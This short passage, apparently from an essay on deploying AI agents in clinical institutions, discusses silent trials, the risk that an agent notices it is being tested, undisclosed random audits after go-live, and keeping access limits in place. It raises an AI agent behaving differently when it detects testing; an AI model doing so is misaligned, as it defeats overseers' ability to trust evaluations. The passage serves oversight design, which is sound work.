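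Silent trials are still somewhat useful for agents, because real cases give a system fewer clues that it is being tested than invented ones do. But an agent may still notice that its actions have no effect. Institutions should therefore keep auditing random samples of real work after go-live, without revealing to the system which cases they will audit. A clean test record is also a weaker reason to remove controls from an agent than from a sepsis model. Limits on which files, accounts and drugs an agent can access should stay in place, because they work even if its behaviour changes.
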